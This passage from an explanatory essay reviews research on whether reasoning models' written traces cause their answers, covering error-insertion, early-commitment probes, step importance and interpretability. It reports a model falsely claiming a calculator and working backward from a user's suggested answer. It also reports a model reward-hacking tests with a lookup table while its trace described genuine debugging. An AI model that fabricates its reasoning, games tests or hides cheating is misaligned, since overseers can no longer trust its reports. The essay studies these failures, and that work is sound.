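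The low rates could have a simpler cause. For this model, the researchers altered steps in the explanation that follows the trace, and by then the model had usually worked out the answer. If the trace was still in its context window, the model could ignore a wrong step and copy the result it had already reached. The low rates would then show only that the explanation after the trace has little effect on the answer, which is unsurprising, and would leave the trace itself untested. Altering steps inside the trace would be a much better test of whether a reasoning model's written steps cause its answer.

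The experiment also has two limits that most others of its kind share. All three models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and many of the inserted errors are ones that no model would naturally write. Jia and Mu reply that models do receive wrong steps they didn't write, for example from a tool or another agent. This is a fair point for programming, where a main agent often has to rely on a second agent's report about the repository.

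A careful programmer who finds a wrong number in their notes should correct it, so a high rate of error propagation is not a sign of good reasoning. By this test, the notes of a programmer who always caught such errors would appear to have no effect on their answers.

### Answers settled before the text ends

Cutting a trace short can show when the model settles on its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B in three ways. They stopped the trace at various points and made the model answer immediately. They also trained a probe, a small program that predicts the model's final answer from its internal activity, and had another model check whether the trace so far indicated an answer.

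On MMLU, the probe usually predicted the final answer from the start, and the forced answers usually matched it, long before a reader could tell what it would be. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence before R1 wrote the first word. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative.

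On the harder questions of GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved together, so R1 seems to have worked out the answer as it wrote. The difference between easier and harder questions was smaller for GPT-OSS, where the probe and the reader improved at noticeably different speeds even on the hard ones.

In one example, the question was what Python 3 does with a Python 2-style print statement, which has no parentheses. R1 at first favoured the answer that is correct for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38 the trace discussed the difference between the two versions, and the text and the probe both switched to another answer at about the same time. This is good evidence that R1 really changed its answer while reasoning, though the question involved only a single line of code.

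Boppana and colleagues also report that moments such as backtracking occur "almost exclusively" in traces where the model's internal confidence shifts, but their figures support a weaker claim. They found 45 such moments per 1,000 steps in ordinary traces and 20 per 1,000 in traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. A written "wait" is therefore some evidence of doubt, but models also write it when their internal confidence is high.

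Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which a model settles on an answer. They cut traces after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence pᵢ in the answer it gave after sentence i. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. They kept only problems that the model got wrong without a trace, so some of the trace must have been useful.

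Confidence usually jumped at one sentence rather than rising gradually. For GPT-OSS-20B on a set of maths problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump came 43% to 68% of the way through this model's trace, depending on the problems, but only 13% to 23% of the way through for a Gemma 4 model. Boppana and colleagues found that early commitment depends on difficulty, but here it depended more on the model family.

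The researchers then changed numbers at random in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on competition maths. The model kept its answer in 61% of cases when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

The comparison is slightly biased toward showing a larger effect from the early text. When the researchers changed the early numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no chance to detect the errors. Changing half of the later numbers still changed 28% of the answers.

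Text that leaves an answer unchanged may still have been worth writing. When programmers test a bug fix and the tests pass, the fix stays the same, but the tests were still useful because they might have failed. To find out whether a model's checks are real, one would have to measure how often they catch the mistake when its first answer is wrong. Scalena and colleagues found that many traces contain confident guesses that the model later gives up. By definition, these guesses come before the boundary, so the method counts a check that catches a mistake as useful text and a check that finds nothing wrong as useless text.

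### Steps that look important and are not

Even when a trace is useful, it can be hard to tell which parts of it matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by having the model continue many times from the text before the step and from the text including it. With 50 continuations from each point, they estimated

importance = P(same final answer, with the step) − P(same final answer, without it)

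Leaving out the step doesn't mean forbidding it. The model writes whatever it would normally write next, which may be much the same thing.

In one trace on a geometry problem, two sentences that look equally important on the page had different effects on the probability of the model's final answer. The model first wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem and should check, which had no effect. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, which led it to a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

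Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it very probably changes the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps were consequential in a small Qwen model with thinking off, and even fewer with thinking on. Other models had great difficulty finding these steps by reading the trace. After special training, they did well on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but on traces that ended in a right one, only 8% to 16% of the steps they were most confident about were consequential.

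Much of that 98% of the text may still be necessary. In the program that swaps five variables, a model that writes out the values after every swap needs each line to get the next. But a reliable model would write the same correct line every time, so each line would have an importance of zero. Du and colleagues make the same point about evaluating logical expressions. Their measure identifies the steps where the outcome was in doubt, which in debugging would include choosing the right file to open.

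Du and colleagues draw a more doubtful conclusion about thinking mode. With thinking on, the share of responses that were likely to succeed from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. They take this to mean that the model had effectively solved those problems before it started to write. But the probability of success at the first step comes from continuations in which the model writes out a full trace. That probability would also be high for a model that had not yet computed the answer but could reliably work it out in a hundred steps.

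### Inference inside a forward pass

The experiments described so far compare the text with the answer. Checking whether the text matches the computation requires looking inside the network. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a replacement for parts of the model from components called features, many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. They traced which features influenced which others, then tested the result by changing activity inside the original model.

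Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". It could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The researchers found features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin, although the word "Texas" isn't in the prompt. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

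This is strong evidence that the model made a two-step inference in a single forward pass, without writing out any steps, because a memorized link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't produce the capital of California. Lindsey and colleagues found that such a link exists too, with direct connections from the Dallas features to the Austin ones, so the network was recalling the answer and inferring it at the same time.

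Researchers also examined three written calculations. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the network calculated the square root of 64, as the written steps implied. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate internally. It claimed to have used a calculator, but it didn't have one, and the researchers found no sign of any real calculation. In the third, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model was going to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards, divided 4 by 5 and reported that the cosine was 0.8.

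A programmer reading that last trace would think the model had calculated its way to the user's answer, when it had worked backward from that answer to produce the calculation. These are selected cases, however. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the network was doing.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested the same question on many more cases. Their problems link invented words with facts of the form "the r of X is Y", and the model has to follow two to six links and write down each result. The structure is similar to a chain of function calls. The researchers changed one fact, ran the model again, and recorded its internal activity where it wrote the affected step. They then inserted this activity into the original run and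 checked whether the answer changed to the one the new fact implied.

Replacing Qwen3-4B's internal activity for a word in its written steps changed the answer as predicted in 76.9% of cases, while editing the word itself did so in 88.2%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing exaggerates how much the model relies on its steps. But they replaced the activity at one layer, and the layers before it still carried the original word, so the lower figure may partly reflect an incomplete swap. Changing the fact itself in the same way worked in only 83% of cases.

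Either way, these written steps mattered far more than those in Gemma's school maths. The model couldn't know the answers beforehand, and an altered step looked no more wrong than the original, because it was another invented word with its own facts. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, relied on its steps less often as the chain got longer, falling from 68% of the time with two links to 30% with six. This is the opposite of what Jia and Mu found for harder questions. For Qwen3-4B, the rate stayed between 75% and 79%.

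### The few tests on code

Researchers have run some of these experiments on code, but mostly on short programs. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) changes the value of a variable in a model's own account of how a Python function runs, then checks whether the predicted return value changes to match. Code suits this test because each change has exactly one correct result. *RFEval* (2026) alters a model's reasoning on several kinds of task, including writing code. There the most common problem, at 51%, was that the answer did not reflect the altered reasoning. *Poison Valleys* (2026), which is closer to debugging, plants a specific misconception at one stage of a code repair and traces its effect on the finished program.

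Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, show how misleading a trace about code can become. They gave a small Gemma model faulty programs and some of the tests, and used reinforcement learning to reward it for passing those tests. It soon passed nearly all of them, but its pass rate on hidden tests stayed at about 32%, because many of its solutions just looked up the expected answers in a table, as Block's machine does. With ordinary training, the traces almost never mentioned the table, and could describe a genuine analysis of the bug instead.

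The researchers then changed the training so that only the positions in the trace contributed directly to the weight updates. The model cheated as before, but its traces now often contained the table. Whether a trace reveals what the model is doing therefore depends partly on training details that OpenAI has never published for o3. However, the test for disclosure was fairly crude, since it checked whether the trace contained code for a table.

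Nobody appears to have published an experiment of this kind on a cause that spans several files of a repository. In the shop program, a researcher could edit the sentence in the trace that calls the discount a percentage, so that it says euros, and let the model continue. If the model still named line 12, it might have ignored its own trace or reread `rules.py`. Removing that file from the context window at the same time as editing the trace would distinguish between these explanations. With an agent, the researcher would also have to block later searches, since it could recover the fact by reopening the file.

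For o3 itself, outsiders can't run the experiment at all, because it requires reading and editing the raw trace.

### From "unfaithful" to "not reasoning"

Reasoning could happen outside the written trace, so results like these don't justify some people's conclusion that reasoning models don't reason. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, inferred Texas from Dallas without writing it down. If a researcher had inserted a sentence saying that Dallas is in Ohio and the model had still answered "Austin", the model would have made the inference even though the written sentence had no effect on its answer. Jia and Mu accept this, and say that frequent bypass of the trace is compatible with robust internal shortcuts that solve the problem.

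People also misreport their reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the rightmost pair and explained their choice by its quality. None mentioned its position. Most people would conclude that these shoppers had poor access to what had influenced them, not that they were incapable of reasoning.

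The comparison works less well in other respects. The shoppers explained a choice they had already made, whereas a model writes its trace before the answer and can use it to reach that answer. We also have plenty of other evidence that people reason, so a false report gives us little cause to doubt that they do. For a language model, the trace was supposed to be the main evidence. If it is unreliable, we have to rely on performance on unfamiliar problems and on experiments inside the network.

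Whether the written steps cause the answer matters more under some definitions of reasoning than others. It makes no difference under Rothschild's, which is about the quality and range of the inferences. It matters more under Kempt and Lavie's, in which a model reasons by working through a problem in writing and correcting itself. When the probe can detect the answer before the first word and the model then writes as if it were recalling it, the text imitates reasoning without contributing to the answer. If reasoning is defined as an adaptive search, written steps that don't affect the answer mean only that any search took place inside the forward passes.

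A model can do only a limited amount of computation without writing out steps, as the problem of the five swapped variables showed. So when it correctly follows a long chain that it couldn't have remembered or guessed, it probably used its written steps, or at least the extra computation that came with them. Written steps are most likely to have no effect on the answer when the problem is easy, which is also when a programmer needs them least.

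An unfaithful trace can also be a correct explanation of the bug. If a model recognizes the mistake in line 12 at once and then writes out how the discount gets from line 13 to line 12, the text may misrepresent how the model found the mistake. But it correctly explains why the shop's bill is wrong, and the programmer can check each step against the code.
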